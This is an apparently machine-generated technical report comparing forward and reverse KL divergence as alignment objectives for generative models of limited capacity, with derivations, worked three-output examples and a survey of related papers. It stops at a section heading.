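# Forward and reverse KL as alignment targets when the model has limited capacity

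## What is being matched, and what is a divergence?

Aligning a generative model with human preferences means adjusting an existing model, such as a language model or an image generator, so that people like more of what it produces. Researchers often describe the goal as a target probability distribution, in which well-liked outputs are more likely than they were before and disliked ones less likely. Training moves the model towards the target, and a divergence measures how far the model still is from it. A divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, so there are two versions, forward KL and reverse KL. If a model is flexible enough to reproduce the target, doing so brings both to zero. A model of limited capacity can only approximate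 the target, and its best approximation under forward KL may be a poor one under reverse KL.

### The policy and the reward

For a given prompt, a generative model assigns a probability to every output it could produce. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Diffusion and flow models, which turn random noise into images, also define a distribution over outputs. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to them, although in practice calculating an image's exact probability takes too much computation to do during training.

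The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the prompt as the situation and the complete output as a single action. The policy, written π, is then the generative model being trained, seen as a distribution over outputs.

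A reward r(y) is a number that scores an output y. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers usually learn the reward from comparisons: annotators look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

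Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Two outputs with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons, and an output that scores one point higher should win about 73%. To fit the scores, developers take a language model, add a small layer that returns one number per output, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded choices. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted preferences. In mathematics or programming, developers can often score correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0 without using annotators.

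### From the reward to a target distribution

A learned reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that maximises it without restraint can end up with high-scoring nonsense. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and floods of special characters among the symptoms. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model as it stood before alignment. This gives the KL-regularised objective:

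J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over outputs sampled from the policy. The regularisation strength β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for departing from the reference model, so the policy stays close to that model when β is large and mostly maximises reward when β is small.

If π may be any distribution at all, one distribution maximises this objective:

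p_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is the target distribution. It multiplies each probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z so that the total is one. A constant added to every reward cancels in that division, so it doesn't matter that comparisons between outputs can't determine the constant. The formula is not specific to text. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states it for a general reference distribution, provided that Z is positive and finite and the expectations involved are finite too. The paper applies it both to the images that a generator produces and to the random noise from which the generator starts.

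The formula lets us score an output, up to the constant Z, but not generate one. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the form of the reweighted distribution, which, unlike a language model, gives no direct way to generate text token by token from left to right. This is why we train a policy to approximate that distribution.

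A prompt with only three possible outputs is enough to see the parts at work. The reference model is uniform and gives each output a probability of 1/3. The first and third outputs are good, with reward 1, and the middle one is bad, with reward 0. Let β = 1/ln 24.5 ≈ 0.313. Then exp(1/β) = 24.5, so the target makes each good output 24.5 times as likely as the bad one:

p_β = (0.49, 0.02, 0.49)

The target puts 2% on the bad output because this makes the objective J higher than putting nothing there. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the two good outputs has the full average reward of 1 and a penalty of about 0.127, so J ≈ 0.873. The target has an average reward of only 0.98, but its penalty is about 0.100, so J ≈ 0.880. Putting all the probability on one good output lowers J to about 0.657, slightly below the 0.667 of the untouched reference model. A larger β would bring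 the target nearer to uniform. At β = 1 it would be roughly (0.42, 0.16, 0.42).

### Two directions of KL

For a policy π and a target p the two divergences are

reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/p(y))

forward KL: KL(p‖π) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/π(y))

Forward and reverse KL both compare the policy's probability for each output with the target's, but they weight the outputs differently. Reverse KL averages this comparison over the policy's samples, so an output that the policy rarely produces contributes little, even if it is likely under the target. Forward KL averages over the target's samples, so the same omission contributes a lot. KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because swapping the two distributions generally changes the result.

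The table gives both values, in natural logarithms, for four policies against the target (0.49, 0.02, 0.49).

| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), the target itself | 0 | 0 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), the reference model | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), nearly all on one good output | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| (0.50, 0, 0.50), never the bad output | 0.02 | infinite |

Forward KL is infinite whenever the policy gives zero probability to an output that has positive probability under the target, because the logarithm then contains a division by zero. Han and colleagues state this as a condition on supports (the sets of outputs with positive probability). Forward KL can be finite only if the target's support lies inside the policy's. This condition doesn't depend on the quality of the outputs. In the last row of the table, the policy that never produces the bad output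 has a perfect average reward but an infinite forward KL, because the target gives that output a probability of 2%.

Reverse KL is infinite in the opposite case, when the policy gives positive probability to an output that the target excludes. With finite rewards, p_β excludes nothing that the reference model allows, so in the three-output example the reverse KL is finite for every policy. Go and colleagues also study a target that does exclude outputs. This is the filtered model, which conditions the reference model on passing a yes-or-no check, such as containing no curse word, and gives probability zero to texts that fail. An ordinary language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so its reverse KL to a filtered model that excludes anything is infinite whatever its parameters, while the forward KL can still be finite.

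The two directions also require different samples. Reverse KL uses samples from the policy, and developers can draw as many of these as they like. Forward KL uses samples from the target, which are usually harder to get. When a dataset stands in for the target, minimising forward KL is equivalent to ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of the examples in the dataset.

### A family that contains both

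The two KL divergences belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each member comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0, its generator. In the form that Go and colleagues use, the definition is

D_f(π‖p) = E_{y∼p}[f(π(y)/p(y))] + f′(∞) · π(p = 0)

The first term applies f to the ratio of the two probabilities and averages the result over the target. The second covers outputs to which the target gives zero probability. It multiplies π(p = 0), the total probability that the policy gives those outputs, by f′(∞), the limit of t·f(1/t) as t goes to zero. If the target excludes nothing that the policy produces, this term is zero. Similarly, f(0) multiplies the target's total probability on outputs that the policy never produces. Much of how a divergence treats zero probabilities therefore depends on f(0) and f′(∞).

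| Divergence | Generator f(t) | f(0): price where the policy has no probability | f′(∞): price where the target has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | infinite | 0 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | 0 | infinite |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log(2t/(t + 1)) + log(2/(t + 1)) | log 2 | log 2 |

Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence are always finite. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With this generator, Jensen–Shannon divergence is the sum of the KL divergences of each distribution from the average of the two.

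The same generator f can give different divergences in different papers, depending on the order of the arguments of D_f. Here the policy is the first argument, so f(t) = −log t gives forward KL. If the target came first, the same function would give reverse KL. Go and colleagues note that replacing f(t) with t·f(1/t) swaps the arguments, so the order is only a convention.

### Matching a target and penalising departure

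A divergence can enter alignment in two places, and the literature often uses the same names for both. The matching divergence measures how far the policy is from a fixed target. Go and colleagues compare four choices of this divergence: forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon. They separate constructing the target from approximating it, and they build targets from a reward, a yes-or-no check or a desired statistic, such as an equal gender balance among the people mentioned in the texts.

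The regularising divergence is the penalty that the objective subtracts from the reward. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varies this penalty by replacing the usual objective with E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β D_f(π, π_ref). Changing the penalty changes which distribution is optimal, even for a policy of unlimited capacity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimum for a forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π). With the rewards and β of the three-output example, its formula gives about (0.46, 0.08, 0.46), which puts roughly four times as much probability on the bad output as the earlier target did. Changing only the matching divergence would have left the target at (0.49, 0.02, 0.49).

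The standard objective J determines both the target and the divergence, which probably explains much of the confusion. Its penalty KL(π‖π_ref) fixes the target as p_β, and maximising J is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to that target.

Papers use "reverse KL" for different divergences. Wang and colleagues use it for the penalty KL(π‖π_ref), Go and colleagues for the matching divergence KL(π‖p), and Ji and colleagues for both within a few pages. In all three papers "reverse" means that the policy comes first, and the reader has to infer the second distribution from context. In this report, unqualified "forward KL" and "reverse KL" refer to divergences between the policy and the target, and a divergence from the reference model is always called a penalty. Code may also estimate a different divergence from the one stated. GX-Chen and colleagues report that GRPO, a reinforcement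 learning algorithm widely used for reasoning models, may have estimated a forward KL penalty where its designers meant a reverse one.

### Misspecification

A real policy is a neural network with a fixed architecture, so training can reach only the distributions that some setting of its parameters produces. Go and colleagues call this family of distributions well-specified if it includes the target and misspecified if it does not. Ji and colleagues describe an expressivity gap between the target and the models available to approximate it. "Limited capacity" here means misspecification, which depends on the target, so a network with billions of parameters may be misspecified for one reward function and well-specified for another.

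In a well-specified family, all the divergences in the table above reach zero at the target and nowhere else, so the choice among them can affect only how easily training gets there. In a misspecified family, some error must remain, and the choice of divergence determines where it falls. For example, suppose the only available policies were the uniform policy and the lopsided policy (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). Minimising reverse KL would select the lopsided policy (0.58, against 0.68 for the uniform one), while minimising forward KL would select the uniform policy (0.32, against 1.24 for the lopsided one).

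## Do forward and reverse KL share an optimum with reinforcement learning?

Maximising the KL-regularised reward and minimising reverse KL to p_β are the same problem, whatever the policy's capacity. Minimising forward KL gives the same solution if the policy can represent p_β, but usually a different one if it cannot. The equivalence with reverse KL follows from an identity with a short proof.

### The identity

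Let q be any distribution over outputs, whether or not a neural network could produce it. Taking the logarithm of the target's formula gives

log p_β(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Substitute this into the definition of reverse KL:

KL(q‖p_β) = E_{y∼q}[log q(y) − log p_β(y)]

= E_{y∼q}[log(q(y)/π_ref(y))] − E_{y∼q}[r(y)]/β + log Z

= KL(q‖π_ref) − E_{y∼q}[r(y)]/β + log Z

The penalty and the reward in the last line add up to −J(q)/β, so KL(q‖p_β) = log Z − J(q)/β. Rearranging gives

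J(q) = β [log Z − KL(q‖p_β)]

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this for any positive β, assuming that the reference model gives every output nonzero probability and that the reward has an upper bound. Together, these assumptions keep Z positive and finite.

We can check this with the three-output example, where Z = (24.5 + 1 + 24.5)/3 ≈ 16.67 and log Z ≈ 2.813. If q is the uniform reference model, J = 2/3 and the reverse KL from q to the target is about 0.681. The right-hand side is then 0.3126 × (2.813 − 0.681) ≈ 0.667, which matches J.

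Since KL is never negative, J can't exceed β log Z, which is about 0.880 in the example. Only p_β reaches that value. Any other policy falls short of it by β times its reverse KL.

### Why limited capacity does not break the equivalence

The identity holds for every policy q, and neither β nor log Z depends on q. A policy with higher J therefore has lower reverse KL, so within any set of policies, however small, the policy that maximises J also minimises reverse KL.

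Suppose again that the only available policies are the uniform policy and the lopsided policy (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). The lopsided policy has J ≈ 0.698 and the uniform policy has J ≈ 0.667, so reinforcement learning selects the lopsided one, as reverse KL did. The difference of 0.031 in J is β times the difference of 0.099 in reverse KL.

A real policy has to serve many prompts with one set of parameters, and Z is different for each prompt. Ji and colleagues show that the objective averaged over prompts still equals −β times the average reverse KL, plus an average of β log Z that the policy cannot affect. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the result for agents that act over many steps, treating the whole sequence of states as the output. In a partly random environment, an agent does not fully control the distribution over sequences. Even an agent of unlimited capacity may then be unable to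 reproduce the target, although the ranking of its available policies still follows reverse KL.

### The two gradients

Training adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps along a gradient, written ∇. The identity holds at every setting of the parameters, so differentiating both sides gives

∇J(π) = −β ∇KL(π‖p_β)

Every exact gradient step that raises J therefore also lowers reverse KL, and the factor β only rescales the learning rate.

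In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of the average reward is E_{y∼π}[r(y) ∇log π(y)]. In J, the effective reward is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which does depend on the parameters, so differentiation produces an extra term, −β E_{y∼π}[∇log π(y)]. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) shows that this term is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. The standard algorithm therefore still applies, with the penalty included in the reward.

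For forward KL, only the term −E_{y∼p_β}[log π(y)] depends on the policy. Its gradient is an average over the target's samples:

−∇KL(p_β‖π) = E_{y∼p_β}[∇log π(y)] = E_{y∼π}[(p_β(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y)]

The last expression uses importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and weights them so that their average matches an average over another. All three objectives then raise or lower log-probabilities, but differ in how much they weight each sample.

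| Direction of training | Samples from | Weight on ∇log π(y) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise J | policy | r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) |
| Lower reverse KL | policy | r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) |
| Lower forward KL | target | 1 |
| Lower forward KL, by importance sampling | policy | p_β(y)/π(y) |

The weight for reverse KL is the logarithm of p_β(y)/π(y), plus the constant log Z. Adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change the average gradient. So when both methods sample from the policy, forward KL weights each output by p_β(y)/π(y), and reverse KL weights it by the logarithm of that ratio.

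Suppose three adjustable scores, or logits, determine the lopsided policy's probabilities. A step on forward KL changes the logits in proportion to (−0.47, 0, 0.47), and a step on reverse KL in proportion to (−0.087, 0.012, 0.076). The policy gives the third output 2% where the target gives it 49%, a ratio of 24.5, whose logarithm is only 3.2. Forward KL raises the third output's logit about six times as much as reverse KL does.

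The gradients do point in the same direction in one common case, the first step of training with a yes-or-no reward. The policy is still the reference model, so each method gives one weight to every output that passes and another to every output that fails. Once we discard the constants, the two gradients are proportional for any architecture. In the three-output example they are (0.157, −0.313, 0.157) for forward KL and (0.355, −0.711, 0.355) for reverse KL. Their directions differ only after training starts to change the relative probabilities of outputs with the same reward.

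### Conditions for a shared optimum

If the policy is unrestricted, J and both KL divergences have the same optimum, p_β. A trained model reaches it under either divergence only if three conditions hold.

The two divergences are guaranteed to share a minimiser only if the policy can represent the target on every prompt at once. Otherwise they can still share one by luck. For example, if the only available policies are the uniform one and (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), the second minimises both divergences. The condition probably fails often. Dymetman points to proofs that, for some language models and some simple checks, no model that writes token by token can match the filtered model, and adds that researchers suspect this is true even when the check is for a particular word.

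The supports must also be compatible, as those of p_β and an ordinary language model are when rewards are finite. Reverse KL to the filtered model, p\*, is infinite, as noted earlier, but Dymetman shows that p_β approaches p\* as β falls, with

KL(p\*‖p_β) = log(1 + ((1 − A)/A) exp(−1/β))

where A is the probability that an output of the reference model passes. In the three-output example this is already down to 0.02. Forward KL can use the filtered model itself as the target, while KL-regularised reinforcement learning can only use a nearby p_β.

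Finally, the optimiser may fail to find the minimum. In a small test, Dymetman used sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and rewarded those whose first and last tokens matched. One of the policies could represent the target exactly, but gradient ascent on J from the reference model still collapsed it onto very few sequences when β was small. The calculation included all 27 sequences, so sampling noise was not the cause. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the collapse was due to the training path.

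Go and colleagues ran a larger test in which the policy had the same architecture as the target. Under reverse KL, the policy lost much of its diversity early in training, then recovered and covered the rest of the target. Under forward KL, it stayed considerably further from the target. Evidently, training can get closer to a shared optimum under one divergence than under the other.

Developers may also stop training before reaching any optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses how to steer models trained for prediction, observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model. A policy from early stopping need not minimise either divergence, so we can infer little about it from the theorem about optima.

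### From reward maximisation to distribution matching

Researchers had compared the two directions of KL before anyone used them to align large language models. In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) worked on speech recognition and translation, where each training input comes with a correct answer. They rewarded an output according to its edit distance from that answer, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two. Their reinforcement learning objective included an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. Its optimum is proportional to exp(reward/τ), where the temperature τ plays the role of β.

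Norouzi and colleagues' own method minimised forward KL to the same distribution. It sampled altered versions of the correct answer, mostly close ones when the temperature τ was small, and trained on them in the usual supervised way. At τ = 0 every sample is the correct answer, and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. They noted that their objective and the reinforcement learning one had the same global optimum but used KL in opposite directions. They also showed that the gap between the two objectives is 1/(4τ²) times a difference between two variances of the mismatch between the model's scores and the rewards. The gap closes as the scores approach the rewards, and a low temperature magnifies any remaining mismatch.

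The method improved on maximum likelihood in both tasks. This shows that forward KL can work in practice, although maximum likelihood is a different baseline from reinforcement learning.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) starts not from a reward but from properties that the model's output should have on average, such as every text being about sport and half of the texts mentioning a female character. The target is the distribution with these properties that has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. Its probabilities are proportional to those of the reference model multiplied by exp(Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(y)), where each φᵢ measures a property and each λᵢ is fitted to bring that property's average to the desired value. If the reward is the only property and λ = 1/β, the target is p_β. Khalifa and colleagues then trained a policy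 to match the target by minimizing forward KL. Their method allows requirements on the whole distribution, such as the 50% share, that a fixed score for each text cannot express.

In 2022 Korbak and colleagues connected this approach to KL-regularised reinforcement learning. They proved that maximising J is equivalent to minimising reverse KL, both for a restricted family of policies and for all distributions. An earlier paper on learning from human preferences, they remarked, had mentioned the optimum p_β without deriving it. They also asked whether minimising forward KL amounts to maximising a reward of p_β(y)/π(y). The gradients have the same form, but the two are not equivalent, because the average of that ratio under the policy is always 1.

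Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave the identity a second interpretation. The reference model is a prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence about each output, and p_β is the posterior. To make the evidence a probability they assumed that no reward is above zero, which costs nothing because subtracting a constant from all rewards leaves p_β unchanged. Z is then the total probability of the evidence, and for any policy

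log Z ≥ J(π)/β

Statisticians call the right-hand side an evidence lower bound, and maximising it is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior. By the identity, the difference between the two sides equals KL(π‖p_β).

The paper uses this to separate the choice of target from the choice of how to approximate it. It also argues that divergence minimisation accounts for the success of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Maximising reward alone leads to degenerate text, while minimising forward KL works well and isn't reinforcement learning. That is a good argument for a spread-out target. The paper also uses it to explain why trained models stay diverse, which is less convincing because a policy with limited capacity can be far less diverse than the posterior it approximates. The argument does not favour either direction of KL, and the paper concedes that the Bayesian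 view so far gives little guidance on practical choices such as hyperparameters.

### Why forward KL is harder to optimise

Forward KL was the easier direction for Norouzi and colleagues because their reward measured distance from a known answer. They could sample from p_β by picking a distance at random with the right probability and then a sentence at roughly that distance. The target also stayed fixed throughout training, whereas reinforcement learning samples from a policy that keeps changing and may rarely produce anything with a high reward. Their sampling method doesn't work with a learned reward for open-ended text.

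Khalifa and colleagues dealt with this by importance sampling. They drew texts from a proposal distribution, which must give some probability to every text the target can produce, and weighted each text by the ratio of target to proposal. The first proposal was the reference model, and the policy replaced the current proposal whenever it was closer to the target in forward KL. The weights become more even as the proposal approaches the target, and if the two matched, the method would become ordinary supervised training.

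The difficulty is greatest at the start, when the reference model is the proposal and the weight of an output is exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Halving β squares the exponential, so the differences between weights grow quickly and a few samples can dominate the estimate. The reverse-KL weight at the same point is r(y)/β, which only doubles when β is halved.

If the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the variance of the forward-KL weights is exp(1/β²) − 1. That is about 1.7 at β = 1, 54 at β = 0.5 and 8.9 million at β = 0.25. With a yes-or-no reward, the variance cannot exceed (1 − A)/A, where A is the fraction of the reference model's outputs that pass, but this limit is high when A is small. With A = 0.001, the variance rises from 0.003 at β = 1 to about 914 at β = 0.1.

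*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (Kobayashi, 2021) found the same contrast in reinforcement learning for simulated robots. Its objective isn't identical to matching p_β, because it also pushes the policy away from a "non-optimal" one. But its gradient weights are exponential in an action's advantage (how much better it is than average) divided by a temperature, while the conventional weights are linear. A moderate version of this weighting learned faster and earned higher rewards, but too strong a version made the results more variable.

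Subtracting a baseline from the weights removes some of the noise without changing the average gradient. In reinforcement learning the baseline is usually the average reward, which has to be estimated again as the policy changes. For forward KL, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues showed that the baseline is a constant, equal to 1 when the target is normalised. In their experiments, subtracting it improved stability with small batches and reduced the number of samples needed.

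Noise can cancel the advantage of optimising the divergence one cares about. Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 to include a given word in its output. The rarest word, "Wikileaks", appeared in about 8 in a million of the original model's texts, so the filtered model makes each text containing it about 125,000 times as likely. Averaged over four such words, the policies trained on forward KL ended further from the target than those trained on other divergences, even when distance was measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that the high variance of the weights is the cause. In a follow-up with the word "amazing", larger batches reduced the variance, but forward KL still did comparatively worse.

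## Where does probability go when the model cannot represent the target?

Even if sampling noise were no problem and training always found the best policy the model can represent, limited capacity would make some error unavoidable. A policy with a single parameter is enough to show where each direction of KL would leave that error.

### A policy with one parameter

Take the target (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) again, and suppose that the policy writes two tokens, each of them either a or b. It picks b with probability θ each time and ignores the other token. The first output is "aa", the third is "bb", and the bad one in the middle is a mixture, "ab" or "ba". The available policies are then the binomial distributions

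π_θ = ((1 − θ)², 2θ(1 − θ), θ²)

In the target, the two tokens agree 98% of the time, and a and b are equally common. No value of θ achieves this, because the tokens are independent under the model.

Minimising forward KL means maximising the average of log π_θ over outputs drawn from the target. For this family, that average is log θ + log(1 − θ) plus a constant, which is largest at θ = 0.5. The policy then produces one b per output on average, as the target does, but half of its outputs are bad.

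Reverse KL works out as

KL(π_θ‖p_β) = 2θ(1 − θ) log 49 − 2H(θ) − log 0.49

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) is the entropy of one token. The first term grows with the share of mixed outputs, and the second falls as the policy spreads out. The minimum is at θ ≈ 0.024 or its mirror image, θ ≈ 0.976.

| Best policy under | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
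| Forward KL (θ = 0.5) | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | 0.60 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| Reverse KL (θ ≈ 0.024) | (0.953, 0.047, 0.0006) | 2.96 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The first policy produces both good outputs but also produces the bad one 25 times as often as the target does. The second produces one good output but almost never the other, and it rarely produces the bad one. Ji and colleagues call the first pattern mean-seeking and the second mode-seeking. They point out that the mean of two likely outputs may be unlikely. In text, such a "mean" might start like one good answer and end like another.

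In practice, training starts from a policy that the network can represent, but the uniform reference model in this example is not a binomial policy. We can get the same target from a binomial reference model by taking θ = 0.5 and setting β = 1/ln 49 ≈ 0.257. The best policy under forward KL is then the reference model itself, so training on forward KL would change nothing. The gradient of reverse KL is also zero at θ = 0.5, by symmetry, but reverse KL has a local maximum there, so a tiny random perturbation determines which of the two good outputs the policy moves towards.

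Forward and reverse KL can agree when the target is less sharply peaked. If the target gives both good outputs the same probability, both directions select θ = 0.5 as long as each good output is at most e²/2 ≈ 3.7 times as likely as the bad one. With the uniform reference model and β = 1, each good output is about 2.7 times as likely, so both directions select a policy that produces the bad output 50% of the time, compared with 16% under the target.

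A more flexible policy can also match the target exactly. Suppose the policy first tosses a fair coin, then uses θ ≈ 0.0101 after heads and θ ≈ 0.9899 after tails. This equal mixture of two binomials is exactly (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), so both divergences are zero. An ordinary language model doesn't need the coin, because its choice of second token can depend on the first. It writes a or b with equal probability and then repeats that token 98% of the time. Similar limits return when the model can use too few earlier tokens, as in a small experiment by Dymetman with a bigram model, which uses only the previous token.

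### How much a small divergence allows

The two kinds of error in the table have a general form. Let B be any set of outputs, such as the bad ones, and let G be all the others. Reverse KL splits into three parts:

KL(π‖p) = d(π(B)‖p(B)) + π(B) KL(π_B‖p_B) + π(G) KL(π_G‖p_G)

Here π_B is the policy's distribution within B, rescaled to total one, and similarly for the others. The first part compares only the total probabilities of the two sets:

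d(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Swapping π and p throughout gives the formula for forward KL. The first part measures leakage, the mismatch in how much probability goes to bad outputs. The other two measure shape, the mismatch in how the policy distributes probability within each set. Dymetman describes a similar split, which Kruszewski and colleagues worked out for another family of divergences.

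In the binomial example, the best policy under forward KL has a remaining forward KL of 0.595, all from leakage. The best policy under reverse KL has a remaining reverse KL of 0.669, with 0.013 from leakage and 0.656 from shape. A yes-or-no check detects only leakage. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) observes that a model that always writes the same valid text would always pass such a check. The paper therefore takes the filtered model as its ideal, because it distorts the original distribution as little as possible.

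The shape terms are never negative, so each divergence is at least as large as its leakage term. This bound is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which merging outcomes into groups cannot increase a divergence. The bound holds for every architecture, with equality if the policy keeps the target's proportions within B and within G.

We can use it to calculate how much harm a small divergence permits. Suppose the target gives a set of harmful outputs a total probability of one in a million. The table shows the largest probability the policy could give them at three levels of divergence, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

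| Divergence from the target | Harmful outputs allowed by forward KL | Harmful outputs allowed by reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 nats | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 63% | 9.5% |

Under forward KL, the limit on the model's probability of harmful outputs is very nearly 1 − exp(−D), where D is the divergence, and it hardly depends on how rare those outputs are in the target. If the target gave them a probability of one in a billion, a forward KL of 0.1 would still allow the model to give them 9.5%. The reverse KL limit would fall only from 1.2% to 0.7%, because the penalty for a harmful output grows with the logarithm of its rarity.

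Reverse KL gives the tighter limit, but 1.2% is still about 12,000 times the target's rate. To guarantee that harmful outputs are at most ten times as common as in the target, we would need a reverse KL below about 0.000014 nats or a forward KL below about 0.000007. These figures are for whole outputs, and an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens. A low divergence of either kind is therefore poor evidence that a rare harm has stayed rare, so developers have to test for the harm directly.

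Forward and reverse KL also give different training signals. With forward KL, the policy trains on samples from the target. About one in a million is harmful, and training raises the probability of that sample like any other. Harmful outputs become less likely only because other outputs become more likely, and a model with limited capacity may not be able to represent that shift. With reverse KL, a harmful output that the policy produces too often receives a large negative weight, but only if it appears in a batch. A harmful output with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in about 10% of batches of 1,000.

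### What omission costs

By the same inequality, a policy that never produces a set of good outputs with probability m under the target can have a reverse KL as low as −log(1 − m). This minimum is 0.051 nats when the set has probability 5% and 0.010 nats when it has probability 1%. Forward KL is infinite in both cases.

For a language model, it is more realistic to assume that a region's probability falls by a finite factor than that it falls to zero. In a simple example, a region has 5% of the probability under the target, and the policy lowers that total but keeps the target's relative probabilities among outputs inside the region and among those outside it.

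| The policy makes the region | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | 0.18 | 0.048 |
| a million times rarer | 0.64 | 0.051 |
| impossible | infinite | 0.051 |

When the model makes a region 100 times rarer than it is in the target, reverse KL has almost reached its limit, so removing the region completely raises it only a little more. Forward KL keeps rising with the logarithm of the reduction.

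This matters for answers that only a minority of people prefer. If such answers have 5% of the target's probability, minimising reverse KL favours dropping them whenever that lets a limited model improve its fit elsewhere by more than about 0.05 nats. Minimising forward KL preserves them much better, but in the binomial example, keeping both good outputs meant putting 50% of the policy's probability on bad ones.

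Forward KL can preserve only what the target contains, and the target may already have lost the minority's answers. Suppose that 10% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and 90% prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled choices scores A lower by log 9 ≈ 2.2. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the target's odds of A against B are 1 to 9^(1/β). A's share of their combined probability is then 10% at β = 1, about 1.2% at β = 0.5 and about three in ten billion at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, a policy that matched the target perfectly would in practice never give answer A, whichever divergence the developers had chosen.

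### When the gap is small

The binomial family misses its target badly. If a family comes close to the target, the two directions nearly agree. To see why, let u(y) = π(y)/p(y) − 1 be the relative error in the probability of output y. Its average under the target is zero, since both distributions sum to one. Expanding the logarithms gives

reverse KL = ½ E_{y∼p}[u²] − (1/6) E_{y∼p}[u³] + …

forward KL = ½ E_{y∼p}[u²] − (1/3) E_{y∼p}[u³] + …

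The divergences have the same leading term and first differ in the cubic term. Jensen–Shannon divergence, with the generator given earlier, also has a leading term proportional to E[u²], with coefficient one quarter. Total variation does not, because it depends on the absolute value of u, which has a corner at zero.

The two best policies therefore approach each other faster than they approach the target. Doubling a small gap roughly doubles the unavoidable error but quadruples the distance between the two best policies. For example, the binomial with θ = 0.3 is (0.49, 0.42, 0.09). For the nearby target (0.51, 0.38, 0.11), the best θ is 0.300 under forward KL and 0.298 under reverse KL. For (0.53, 0.34, 0.13), which is twice as far away, the best values are 0.300 and 0.293. The difference between the two values of θ grows from about 0.0018 to 0.0074.

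The expansion holds only if u is small for the outputs that matter, and a small KL doesn't guarantee this. A policy that gives a region zero probability has u = −1 there, however small the region is. A policy that gives 1.2% probability to outputs whose target probability is one in a million has u ≈ 12,000 there. So forward and reverse KL can produce policies that are nearly the same overall but differ greatly on rare outputs.

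*ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, hints at the size of u in practice. It tracked KL(π‖π_ref), which served as the penalty, and KL(π_ref‖π). Raising β sharply reduced the first, but the second fell much more slowly and remained disproportionately large. The paper reports that only a very strong penalty made the two comparable, and that this suppressed useful exploration along with harmful changes. These divergences compare the policy with the reference model and do not directly measure its distance to p_β. But we would expect a large KL(π_ref‖π) beside a small KL(π‖π_ref) if the policy had made some of its earlier outputs very rare.

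### What autoregressive models cannot represent

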